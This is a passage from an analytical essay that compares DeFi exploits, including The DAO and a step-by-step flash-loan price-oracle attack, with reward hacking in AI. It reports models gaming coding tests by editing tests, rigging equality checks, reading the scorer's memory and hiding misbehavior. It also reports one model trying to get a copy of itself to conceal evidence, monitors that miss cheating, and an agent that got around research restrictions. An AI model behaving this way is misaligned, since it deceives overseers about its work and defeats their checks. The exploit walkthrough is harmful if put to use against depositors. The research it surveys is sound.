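In one attack, which Mark and colleagues call stalking, a holder splits from The DAO and a stranger follows. Anyone may buy tokens in a child DAO during its first 27 days, and the stranger buys at least 53% of them. The victim is the child DAO's curator and can refuse to let the stranger take the ether. But the stranger has enough votes to stop the victim from taking it, and can demand a ransom. If the victim splits again, the stranger can follow again. The stranger's own money is not at risk, because he can also leave by splitting.

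Another attack relied on the rule that a holder who had voted on a proposal could not split or sell until the voting ended. Someone who thought a proposal was bad therefore had a reason to leave rather than vote against it, and those who stayed might not bother to vote if the proposal seemed to be losing. A large holder could wait until the last moment, vote yes with all his tokens, and win funding for his own project.

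Stalking looks like a specification error, because the developers created child DAOs so that people could get their money out, but the rules let a stranger stop them. It is less clear whether the late vote was an error, since a majority of those voting approved the proposal and voting systems reward people who turn up. When Buterin sorted Ethereum's early bugs into categories, he listed The DAO twice, once under reentrancy and once under weaknesses in its incentives so subtle that people argued over whether they were bugs.

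A depositor could have found the reentrancy fault by comparing the code with any sensible description of how a withdrawal should work, but would have needed a view on how the fund should make decisions to find fault with the voting rules.

### The terms and the letter

The terms on The DAO's website gave the code precedence over anything written in English. In Bitcoin Magazine's *A Legal Analysis of the DAO Exploit and Possible Investor Rights*, the lawyer Andrew Hinkes found that the fund's documents were inconsistent about which code this was. One passage located the terms in the code at a particular blockchain address, while another gave a GitHub repository as their sole source. According to the notes in that repository, "contract" was only a programmers' word, and using the software did not create a legally binding contract.

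The blog Financial Cryptography argued that there must have been a legal contract all the same. People who bought tokens clicked a button marked "I Accept". Without some agreement, nobody would have had authority over the fund, and anyone could have claimed it, like an abandoned ship.

The website also warned that holders might lose their ether through bugs or unforeseen attacks. A warning about attacks makes little sense if every use of the code is legitimate. The attacker could reply that the warning was only a description, and that the terms gave the code priority over descriptions. That reply would require him to rely on the sentence that gave the code priority while disregarding everything else the developers had written in English.

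The day after the exploit began, someone posted a letter signed "The Attacker". Morris (2016), in *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*, described it as "claiming to be from the attacker", and its authorship remains unverified. According to CryptoCoinsNews, Buterin noticed that its digital signature began with a value not used in any encoding he knew of, and he declined to trust it. In 2022 a journalist and a blockchain analytics firm claimed to have identified the attacker, but the man they named denied it, according to The Block's *New research claims to identify the man who hacked The DAO* (2022).

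Whoever wrote the letter thanked The DAO for 3,641,694 ether, quoted the terms, and threatened to sue anyone who took part in a fork. Besides claiming that the code permitted the withdrawals, the writer called the extra ether an "intentional feature" and said the developers wanted to promote decentralization by rewarding people who set up child DAOs. So the best-known defense of the exploit also relies on a claim about what the developers intended, and that claim is almost certainly false.

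### Whose intent counts

The definition of I left open whose intent it refers to. There are three main candidates: the developers, the depositors, and the documentation.

The usual definition of an exploit refers to what the developers intended, since they decided what the contract was for and can often say at once whether a result surprised them. But developers can be dishonest. Buterin asks how anyone could be confident that an exchange does not contain a loophole that lets its own team take all the money. If the team put the loophole there on purpose, using it is what the developers intended, even though the depositors lose everything. He adds that smart contracts are supposed to protect people who have no reason to trust the developers.

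Choosing the depositors solves that problem but creates others. There may be thousands of them, and they may disagree. Most have not read the code, so their expectations come from a website or from friends. The DAO attacker was also a depositor, since only token holders could split from The DAO. What most depositors expected, or what an informed depositor would have expected, would be a sensible standard, but somebody would still have to decide which expectations were reasonable.

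Documentation is good evidence of intent because it exists before the dispute and both sides can read it. But it can't be the whole of intent, because then S and I would be the same set and a specification error would be impossible by definition. The DAO's documents also conflicted with one another and disclaimed any authority over the code.

In most exploits, it makes no difference whose intentions count. Any group an arbitrator asked about The DAO would say that a holder should receive one share. People disagree over outcomes that some of them wanted and others did not, or that none of them had considered. Buterin gives the example of a contract whose owner may collect fees. In Rubixi, an early Ethereum game, a naming mistake let any player become the owner. He asks what would follow if another game's developers had made this part of the rules "to add to the fun". The two contracts could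 be identical, but taking the fees would be an exploit in Rubixi and a good move in the other game.

The developers' intent therefore works as a standard for what counts as a bug, as long as they were open about it. A loophole they hid doesn't meet that condition, because they could not have disclosed it and still attracted deposits.

After the exploit, The DAO's developers proposed a counterattack that would use the same fault to move the ether out of the attacker's reach. Hinkes thought the proposal undermined their position because it treated the exploit as a legitimate use of the system. OtterSec's researchers faced the same problem in 2023 when they began writing an exploit to rescue a pool's money. A rescuer and a thief may send the same transactions and differ only in what they do with the money afterwards, which the contract cannot check when it pays.

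### A price-oracle exploit, step by step

In the earlier price-manipulation example, the attacker abandoned his tokens. A slightly more efficient attacker would sell most of them back. Suppose an automated market maker holds 10,000 tokens and $10,000, so their product is 100,000,000 and the price is $1. A lending pool takes its prices from this market maker and lends half the quoted value of any collateral. There are no fees.

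| Step | Market maker afterwards | Price | Attacker's holdings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a flash loan of $90,000 | 10,000 tokens and $10,000 | $1 | $90,000 |
| Buys 9,000 tokens with it | 1,000 tokens and $100,000 | $100 | 9,000 tokens |
| Pledges 2,000 tokens and borrows $100,000 | 1,000 tokens and $100,000 | $100 | 7,000 tokens and $100,000 |
| Sells 7,000 tokens for $87,500 | 8,000 tokens and $12,500 | about $1.56 | $187,500 |
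| Repays the flash loan | 8,000 tokens and $12,500 | about $1.56 | $97,500 |

The attacker keeps $97,500, and the lending pool is left with 2,000 tokens worth $2,000 in place of its $100,000.

As in the earlier example, every contract ran as written, and even the steps that look suspicious broke no rule. The attacker paid an average of $10 for tokens that were worth $1 elsewhere, but no rule forbade overpaying. The price the lending pool relied on was accurate, since the market maker really was charging $100. The attacker never repaid the $100,000, but the pool's remedy for default is to keep the collateral, which he left there.

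If the specification reads "lend half the collateral's value at the market maker's current price", every step is in S as well as T, and the fault is a specification error. If it reads "lend half of what the collateral is worth", the code implements "worth" badly, because the tokens were worth $1 each everywhere except in the market the attacker had just distorted. The developers would say they meant the second version, but they had probably never thought about the difference, because the two versions normally give the same number.

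A more careful rule might value the collateral at what the lending pool would get by selling it at that moment. Selling 2,000 tokens to the market maker at the height of the attack would bring in only $66,667, since each sale pushes the price back down. The pool would then lend $33,333, and the attacker would still keep $30,833. The better rule would therefore reduce the theft by about two-thirds but not prevent it. Buterin foresaw this sort of problem, writing that a list of fairness conditions can grow so long and complicated that it may itself contain a bug.

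A more effective fix is a time-averaged price like Uniswap's. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts* that an attacker with a flash loan has to finish within one transaction, so the distorted price lasts for no time and has no weight in the average. They describe the case of Deus Finance, a lending service that lost $3.1 million. Uniswap offered a protected function for reading prices, but the lending contract divided one of the exchange's current balances by the other. The researchers note that developers often do this to save gas.

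### Three test cases

*Arbitrage.* The lending pool in the example lost $98,000 and the attacker gained $97,500. The other $500 goes to whoever notices that the market maker is still charging about $1.56 for a $1 token. This arbitrageur buys 2,000 tokens elsewhere for $2,000 and sells them to the market maker for $2,500, which brings its price back to $1. The developers of a market maker want such trades, because nothing else keeps its price in line with the rest of the market. Arbitrage of this sort is therefore in I and is not an exploit, even though the arbitrageur, like the attacker, profits from a gap between two prices at other people's expense.

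Front-running is a more doubtful case. It means seeing someone else's waiting transaction and paying a higher fee to get in ahead of it. Zhang and colleagues describe a fault in a lottery run by PancakeSwap, a DeFi exchange. Ticket sales were meant to close before the owner submitted the winning number, but one of the two functions for buying tickets did not check whether they had closed. A player could therefore have read the number in the waiting transaction and bought winning tickets first. The developers clearly meant to prevent this, since that was the purpose of the closing time. An ordinary trading pool has no closing time, and people disagree about whether a trader who front-runs others there has exploited anything.

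*Mango Markets.* In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg put about $10 million into two accounts on Mango Markets, an exchange on the Solana blockchain. One account sold the other a very large number of perpetual futures on MNGO, Mango's own thinly traded token. These futures are bets that gain or lose value as the token's price moves. He then bought MNGO on the exchanges that Mango's oracle used to set its price, and the price rose from about 4 cents to a brief peak of 91 cents. The account that had bought the futures now showed an enormous paper profit. Mango let customers borrow against such profits, and he withdrew roughly $110 million in other people's deposits. He said publicly that his actions were legal and that he had used the platform as designed. He later returned about $67 million under a settlement that Mango's token holders approved.

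The trades resemble the toy example, except that he used his own money and spread them over many transactions instead of relying on a flash loan. The oracle reported prices that people had really paid. The developers meant the exchange to lend against paper profits, but they did not mean to let anyone empty it, so by the definition above this was a specification error and an exploit. That does not make it a crime, a question that American courts took up afterwards.

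In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from Bybit, a conventional exchange run by a company. The ether was in a smart-contract wallet that required several employees' signatures. The thieves had compromised a developer's computer at the firm that supplied the wallet's interface, and they altered the interface to show the employees a routine transfer. The transaction the employees actually signed replaced the wallet's logic with code that the thieves controlled.

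The wallet did what its developers had specified and intended, which was to obey any instruction with enough valid signatures. The signers were misled by what they saw on a screen and approved something they did not intend. A contract also works as intended when a thief steals Alice's key and empties her account. No change to the contract's rules would let it distinguish Alice from someone else using her key, although a delay or a spending limit might reduce the damage. These thefts are not exploits in the sense used here, even though they include some of the largest losses in cryptocurrency's history.

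### How many bugs depend on purpose

Under Buterin's definition every bug involves intent, but auditors do not always have to ask about intent, because some faults have the same symptoms in almost any contract. For example, a program can search for a function that pays out before it updates its records, without knowing what the payment is for. Zhang and colleagues examined the limits of this approach in a study presented at a software engineering conference in 2023.

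They collected 516 bugs serious enough to cost somebody money. Of these, 462 came from contests that rewarded auditors for finding faults in contracts before launch, and 54 came from reports of real attacks and of weaknesses that researchers had disclosed. They excluded attacks that were carried out by insiders, relied on tricking a user, or involved anything off the blockchain, so a theft like Bybit's would not have counted. That left 385 bugs. They then listed the 17 kinds of bug that 37 existing tools could detect and assumed, generously, that each tool worked perfectly. Even so, 306 of the 385 bugs (79%) were of kinds that no tool covered. As a check, they ran two well-known tools on the collection, and neither found any of the 306.

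Nobody may yet have written the right tool for some of these bugs, so it doesn't follow that four-fifths of bugs depend on a contract's purpose. The researchers sorted the 306 into seven categories and judged that five had symptoms general enough for a program to look for, such as reading a price from an exchange's momentary balances. They found no general test for the other two categories, which are errors in a contract's financial calculations and faults peculiar to a single contract. By their counts, these two contain 124 bugs, or 40% of the 306 and about a third of the 385.

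The token contract of a project called Redacted Cartel had such a bug. The contract let Alice give Bob an allowance, which is permission to spend up to a set number of her tokens, say 10. Whenever someone spent Alice's tokens, the contract was supposed to reduce that person's allowance. Because of an error in one line, it instead took the recipient's allowance, subtracted the amount sent, and recorded the result as the spender's. Eve, who has no allowance, could therefore send zero of Alice's tokens to Bob, and the contract would subtract zero from Bob's 10 and record that Eve may spend 10 of Alice's tokens. A reader has to know that an allowance belongs to one particular person to see the error, because the line contains no overflow or suspicious call. Several audits missed it before a researcher reported it and received $560,000.

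The proportions may overstate the share of all bugs that need human judgment if developers used tools to remove the easier ones before the contests began. The tools also date from 2022 or earlier. One of them, Vultron, tested the rule that the total amount of an asset across all accounts should stay the same. Zhang and colleagues point out that lending services break this rule in normal operation, although it seems to hold for any financial contract.

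Other evidence suggests that a third is too low. Some of the five "general" categories still require an auditor to know what a contract is protecting. In one example, token holders elect a contract's owner by sending their tokens to the contract during a two-day vote. Two days is too long for a flash loan, so nobody should be able to borrow the votes. But the contract counts votes by checking its token balance when someone closes the election, and anyone can send it tokens directly at any time. An attacker can wait until the two days are over and then, in one transaction, borrow a majority of the tokens, send them to the contract, close the election, and take the funds as the new owner. The researchers classify this as a way around an access check, a pattern that a program can search for, but someone must first tell the program that the election of an owner needs protection and that sending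 tokens to the contract amounts to voting.

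## Specification gaming in AI, and how far the comparison holds

A lending pool that values collateral at a market maker's current price uses that price as a stand-in for what the collateral is worth. People who train AI systems also use stand-ins. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, a formula scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The score is called the reward, and the designers hope it goes up only when the agent does what they want.

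In *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) report collecting about 60 cases in which an AI system increased its reward without doing what its designers intended. In one case from 2017, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers set the reward to the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm was not touching the block. Picking up the block and placing it is hard, and the arm instead learned to flip it over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

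The flipped block is in S, the set of outcomes the specification allows, but not in I, the set of intended outcomes. A fuller rule would have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Both conditions are easy to leave out because a person asked to stack two blocks would not need to be told them.

### Related terms

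AI researchers often call this behavior reward hacking. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses the term for any way of cheating on a task, but notes that a model receives no reward for its score on a test. The model presumably learned to cheat during training, where cheating was rewarded, and continues to do so when tested.

*Goodhart's law* is the broader observation that a measure tends to mislead once people start optimizing it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings. The law applies to any measure, including ones nobody has written into a rule, whereas specification gaming is a particular behavior that meets a stated objective. A market maker's price fits the law well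 because it is a fairly good guide to what a token is worth until somebody can make money by moving it.

*Reward tampering* means interfering with the process that produces the reward, for instance by altering a sensor or the computer memory that stores the score. The Lego arm did not tamper with its reward, since the height it achieved was real. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that is meant to direct users where they want to go, but instead satisfies them by nudging them to want destinations that are easier to reach. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and admit that the boundary is imprecise. The price-oracle exploit is close to tampering because the attacker changes the price the lending pool reads, though only through ordinary trades.

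### When a reward can be hacked

Skalse and colleagues also gave what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking. A policy, written π, is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average. Let J₁ stand for the true reward, which measures what the designers want, and J₂ for the proxy, which is the formula they wrote. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

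J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Anyone who goes by the proxy will then prefer π, although π′ is better.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms under the proxy (1 to 0) but lower under the true reward (1 to 2). If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, because the one room it leaves out is worth no more than either of the others.

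Even this proxy fails if the robot may act at random. A robot that tosses a coin and cleans the attic only on heads averages ½ under the proxy, while one that always cleans the kitchen gets 0. Under the true reward, the first still averages ½ but the second gets 1, so the proxy ranks them in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. When every randomized policy is available, a pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. When the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, at least one unhackable pair always exists outside those two cases, but the paper's examples show that sensible-looking simplifications of a reward are often hackable.

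The definition is strict because a pair counts as hackable if a reversal exists anywhere, even if no training run would ever find it. Skalse and colleagues accept that this makes their conclusions conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs only when optimizing the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition the less strict of the two.

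For a smart contract, though, the severe definition is the realistic one, because anyone can search T for a harmful sequence. A failed attempt costs only gas, or nothing on a private copy of the chain, and one success can empty the contract. The good behavior of typical users therefore gives its developers little assurance.

### Models that cheat on coding tests

Much of the recent evidence on specification gaming comes from language models that write software. Their code usually counts as correct if it passes automated tests, so passing the tests is a proxy for doing the job.

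*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models exploit differences between a written task and its tests. It takes tasks from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software with many files), and alters the tests to contradict the written task. For example, a model might have to write a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. No honest solution can pass, so every pass counts as cheating, without any need to infer the model's motives. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers confirmed that the benchmark's own correct solution failed the altered tests. The instructions told the models to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a test that was wrong.

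OpenAI's GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected answer had been changed, but only 2.9% of the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the faulty test and returned the expected answer, or that counted the test's calls to a function and returned a different answer on the second call. A few redefined the equality operator so that every comparison returned true.

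The wording of the instructions greatly affected cheating on LiveCodeBench. On tasks whose tests contradicted each other, GPT-5's cheating rate ranged from 92% under loose instructions to 1% under the strictest, and the rate for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, ranged from over 85% to 33%. The loosest instructions asked the model both to follow the specification and to "pass all tests", which is impossible on these tasks, so some of that cheating may have been a reasonable reading of contradictory instructions. But rates were also above 85% under a version that left out the words about passing all tests.

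Another remedy was to let the model end the task by asking for a human. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

These tasks measure what a model does in the unusual situation where it has no honest way to succeed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) covers a wider range, with eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one, a sales agent that is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter can log an invalid sale. In another, a customer-service agent must give every customer a link to rate its performance, and the researchers check whether it leaves the link out more often when the customer is angry. Every leading model they tested gamed the specification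 at least some of the time in most settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most, and two Claude models did so least.

They also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve their reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in all four, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may come from ability, since before training some models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. Telling models not to use a particular exploit lowered the rate for nearly all of them but did not bring it to zero, and in practice a designer would seldom know which exploit to forbid.

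Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier. In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup (METR, 2026). In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another it used exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR also estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs with cheating.

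| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust, and its tasks are not reliable at the upper end of this range. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions. Even so, the highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although every row uses the same recorded runs. Counting the cheats as successes amounts to taking the purists' view of The DAO, that any result the code accepts is legitimate.

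### Buterin and Schneier

Buterin made the comparison with AI in a June 2016 essay on implementation and intent. He argued that intent is too complicated for anyone to write down in full, a point he took from AI safety researchers, who call it complexity of value. People care about so many things that any list will leave something out, and a superintelligent AI would search everything the list allows. An AI told to cure cancer might eliminate most of it through molecular biology and the rest by killing everyone. If it were also told not to kill, it might freeze everyone, on the grounds that it could wake them if it wanted to.

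In July 2016 he returned to the subject in *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More*. Cryptoeconomics is the design of incentives for blockchains, and "x-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction. He wrote that researchers in both fields are trying to regulate something complex and clever with something "simple and dumb" that is hard to change once it exists. He playfully described AI safety as people with an IQ of 150 trying to control agents with an IQ of 6,000, and cryptoeconomics as programs with an IQ of 5 trying to control people with an IQ of 150.

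In his comparison, people are the slow-witted rule-makers in AI safety but the dangerous optimizers on a blockchain. He thought the fields could still share remedies. Nobody can prove that a contract is honest, but one can prove narrower properties, such as that a certain action always takes at least seven days. He hoped similar proofs would rule out some simple bugs in reward functions.

*From Asimov's Laws to Ethereum's Protocol* (2023), the program of a one-day workshop, opens with the question from the July essay. One speaker, Daian, who had traced the fault in The DAO's code, proposed cryptocurrencies as a "hyper-realistic and ultra-adversarial sandbox" for testing assumptions about how agents behave.

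In *The Coming AI Hackers*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2021) defines a hack as something a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. He applies the definition to any system of rules, including tax codes, sports and frequent-flier programs, and describes his subject as a generalization of specification gaming. In the notation used for smart contracts, his hacks are outcomes in T but outside I.

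He also distinguishes a bug from a vulnerability. A typo in the 2017 US tax law classed military death benefits as earned income, and some bereaved families received unexpected tax bills of $10,000 or more. The typo was a bug but not a vulnerability, because nobody could profit from it.

His definition fits exploits closely except for the word "anticipated". Someone warned Parity about its library three months before a user deleted the library, and Mark, Zamfir and Sirer published the stalking attack on The DAO before anyone could try it. A developer who has heard about a weakness but not yet fixed it has anticipated the attack without intending to allow it. Whether the designers wanted the behavior is therefore a better test than whether they anticipated it.

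### The two sides item by item

| | Lending pool with a faulty price | Lego arm | Language model on a coding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | The pool's developers | The researchers who train the arm | Whoever sets the task |
| Written rule | The contract's code | The reward formula | The tests and the program that scores them |
| Optimizer | An attacker who wants money | The training process | The model, with habits from its training |
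| Unintended result | A large loan against nearly worthless tokens | A flipped block | Code that passes and does not do the job |
| Repair | Deploy a new contract, or upgrade if the design allows it | Rewrite the formula and train again | Correct or hide the tests and run them again |

In all three columns, the rule is simpler than what the designer meant, and the optimizer tries options the designer did not consider. The same flaw also does more harm when the search is stronger. Krakovna and colleagues note that a poor learning algorithm may never find the strange solution that a slightly wrong reward permits, so it may end up closer to what the designer wanted. Flash loans similarly made some DeFi lending pools unsafe without any change to the pools' code.

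In some of the collected cases, the fault is in the system underlying the rule. One simulated robot was supposed to learn to walk, but it hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because the simulator allowed a movement that real physics would not. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such results to false assumptions that designers may not have realized they were making. The developers of the Curve pools made a false assumption of this kind about their compiler.

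Researchers in both fields also have trouble telling a loophole from a good idea. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, helped by a move in their second game, the 37th, that astonished human experts. The move was as unexpected as the flipped block, but people admired it because AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win at Go. Krakovna and colleagues place the two at opposite ends of a spectrum and say that nobody has an objective way to separate them. In DeFi, arbitrage corresponds to AlphaGo's move and price manipulation to the flipped block.

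### Where the comparison weakens

The Lego arm had no aims before training began. The reward formula gave it whatever tendencies it has, and was also used to score the result. A contract doesn't give an attacker his aims. He already wants money, and the code only determines which of his moves will work. A profitable exploit is therefore a success by his own standard.

A faulty lending pool may well attract thieves and encourage them to try again, but it does not create them, whereas a faulty reward may produce an agent that also cheats in other settings. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found more gaming after reinforcement learning even in settings unlike the mathematics and coding problems that made up much of the training.

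The difference is smaller for a model that is tested after training. METR observed of its own evaluations that the score no longer shapes the model. Like an attacker approaching a contract, the model arrives with tendencies it acquired elsewhere, and the test can only accept or reject what the model submits.

A human attacker also usually knows that the developers did not mean to allow the exploit. In *When AIs Start Hacking*, Schneier (2021) expected AI systems to lack this awareness. His example was Volkswagen, whose engineers knowingly cheated by programming cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. He argued that an AI system told to maximize performance and pass the test might find the same trick without knowing it was cheating.

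That was a fair description of the agents of the time, but by 2025 it no longer fitted the best language models. METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The model's code searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and disabled part of the mechanism that timed it. When METR then asked whether this plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered no in all ten attempts.

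The model's later answer shows that it can classify the behavior as unwanted, but is weaker evidence of what went on while it was working. However, o3's comments in the code described the shortcut openly. Instructions also had little effect. On one task, METR added a sentence telling o3 either to solve the task as intended or not to cheat, and it still planned to cheat in most of its runs. When the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with consequential research, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs, although METR suspects that the story looked contrived. On some other tasks, o3 consistently said that its shortcuts were what the user wanted.

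Concealment would be better evidence that a model recognizes when it is departing from what people want, because there is no reason to hide something everyone approves of. METR's 2026 post lists hiding misbehavior among GPT-5.6 Sol's tendencies. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported to METR, a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. So recent models do seem to have some grasp of when they are departing from people's wishes, and in this respect they resemble the DAO attacker more than the Lego arm. Human attackers vary as well, and Eisenberg publicly insisted that he had used Mango Markets as designed.

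People and models differ more clearly in restraint. METR pays people to attempt its tasks and gives them a financial reason to score well, yet in 2025 it knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did. They had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them. Most people's restraint does little to protect a blockchain contract, because anyone with an internet connection can reach it and it has to withstand the least scrupulous of them.

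When an attacker drains a lending pool, each depositor loses a known amount. The flipped block caused no losses, and METR called the cheating it observed in 2025 relatively benign because it was easy to notice. Someone who relies on code that only appears to work can suffer a loss, but the loss tends to come later and is harder to trace.

DeFi exploits raise a question about whose intent counts that rarely arises in an AI laboratory, where the person who wrote the rule is usually also the person it failed. In DeFi, the developers write the rule and the depositors lose the money, so the intentions of both groups may matter.

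Finally, a flawed rule is easier to repair in AI research than in an immutable contract. Researchers can rewrite a reward formula and train the arm again, which takes some computing time. The developers of an immutable contract can only publish a new one and ask people to move any remaining money. Testers can also keep the rule secret, which is impossible with public code. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, cheating fell almost to zero, though the models also did worse on the original, honest tasks. METR found that o3 cheated more than 43 times as often on a group of tasks where it could read the entire scoring function as on METR's other tasks. METR notes that those tasks may also have been harder, but if visibility was part of the reason, smart contracts are at a disadvantage, because everyone can read their bytecode.

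METR warns that retraining a model by punishing it whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on the more complex repairs. METR thinks it is safer, though harder, to use the monitor's findings to fix the scoring program instead of punishing the model. Smart contract developers have always worked this way, since they can change their code but not the people who attack it.

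### Does the comparison excuse theft?

One moral objection to the comparison is that it seems to excuse the attacker. Krakovna and colleagues write that specification gaming results from a badly specified task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm", and nobody blames the arm for flipping the block. If an exploit is the same phenomenon, the fault would seem to lie entirely with the developers, and the attacker would only have found the best available solution. Sirer's suggestion that people should congratulate the DAO attacker would then be right.

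Explaining how a rule failed does not give anyone permission to exploit the failure. An investigator may find that a bank lost money because its software rounded fractions of a cent the wrong way, and a court may still convict the clerk who collected them. The bank can use the explanation to repair its software, but whether the clerk was entitled to the money depends on other facts, such as what he knew and what he had agreed to.

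The robot arm is not to blame because, unlike the DAO attacker, it did not understand what the researchers wanted and could not have decided to respect it. Krakovna and colleagues also point out that finding a clever loophole is a good sign if researchers only want to know how good a learning algorithm is, but a failure if they want the blocks stacked. An exploit can be judged in the same two ways, so one can admire the DAO attacker's ingenuity and still want the ether back.

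This reply also means that the comparison cannot be used to condemn anyone. Schneier counts as hacks both the theft of personal data on 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax and an arrangement of Irish and Dutch subsidiaries that let American companies avoid tax. The break-in was a crime, but tax avoidance is generally legal, so a judge would need to know much more about a transaction than that it was an exploit.

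### The closest and the most remote cases

The AI cases closest to DeFi exploits are those in which a model finds a fault in a simulator or a set of tests. As in a smart contract, the rule is a program that was in place before the model encountered it and that accepts or rejects each attempt mechanically, and the designer's intent is usually clear. GPT-5.6 Sol's extraction of a hidden answer has all these features, and so does the sliding robot, except that the robot was still being trained. The attack on Yearn Finance, in which lopsided deposits made an approximation break down, could fit in the DeepMind collection.

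ImpossibleBench is a slightly weaker comparison to DeFi exploits, because the models it tested had no honest way to pass, while someone who notices a fault in a lending pool can always borrow normally or leave the pool alone.

The comparison is looser when human judgment replaces a formula. In one experiment, human evaluators watched a simulated hand through a camera and rated how well it grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to hold it. This is more like the Bybit theft, where employees approved a transaction because of what they saw on a screen, than the DAO exploit. In both cases people were deceived, and there was no faulty line of code for an auditor to find.

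Buterin's hypothetical order to cure cancer resembles a DeFi exploit even less. The order is given in ordinary language, and no virtual machine determines which outcomes satisfy it. Whether a world of frozen people counts as cured depends on what the words mean, whereas validators can confirm that a withdrawal went through by running the bytecode.

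## AI agents rewarded for finding exploits

Since 2025, researchers have given AI agents copies of real smart contracts and scored the agents on how much money they take out. An agent here is a language model that can run commands, write programs and see the results. The contract accepts or rejects the agent's transactions, and a scoring program checks whether the agent gained money. The agent's task is to game the contract, but it may also game the scoring program. That would be reward hacking, because the agent would score well without showing that it can build an exploit, which is what the researchers want to know.

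Blockchains suit these experiments because they are public and deterministic. A researcher can copy a chain as it stood just before a real attack and run new transactions on the private copy. The copy responds as the real chain would have, and nobody loses money. Many of the cases come from DeFiHackLabs, a public collection of past attacks that contributors have rewritten as runnable scripts.

### The a16z crypto experiment

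In 2026 Daejun Park and Matt Gleason of a16z crypto tested whether someone with no expertise could carry out a price-manipulation exploit using an ordinary coding agent. a16z crypto is the cryptocurrency investment arm of Andreessen Horowitz, so it has a financial interest in the safety of DeFi.

The experiment covered 20 past incidents on Ethereum and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the model GPT-5.4. The agent was told which contract to attack and that its price could be manipulated, but not how. An attempt succeeded if it made more than $100 on a copy of the blockchain.

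The agent succeeded in 10 of the 20 cases. Park and Gleason then discovered that it had been looking up transactions from after the date of the copy, including the real attacks, and using them as models. Its exploits made money, so they met the written criterion, but they did not show that the agent could devise an exploit. The instruction Park and Gleason quote did not forbid looking at later transactions, and a person given the same task might have considered doing so ordinary research.

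Once the researchers cut off access to later transactions, the agent succeeded in only 2 of the 20 cases. (In one case it got around the new restrictions and consulted the real attack again, and they closed that gap too.)

Park and Gleason next had an AI system analyze all 20 incidents, grouped the weaknesses into patterns, and wrote a procedure and templates to guide the agent. With this help, the agent succeeded in 14 of the 20 cases. Because the guidance came from the same incidents used in the test, the 70% success rate is closer to an upper bound than to a forecast for unfamiliar contracts. Park and Gleason say it would take more experiments to find out whether the guidance works elsewhere.

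The agent identified the weakness even in the cases where it failed, but it had help, because the instruction named the type of weakness and the guidance covered every example. It failed to turn the weakness into a profit. In one case it compared the cost of the manipulation with the profit from each market separately and decided that none was worth attacking, whereas the real attacker had combined several. In another it found the right strategy but underestimated the profit and gave up.

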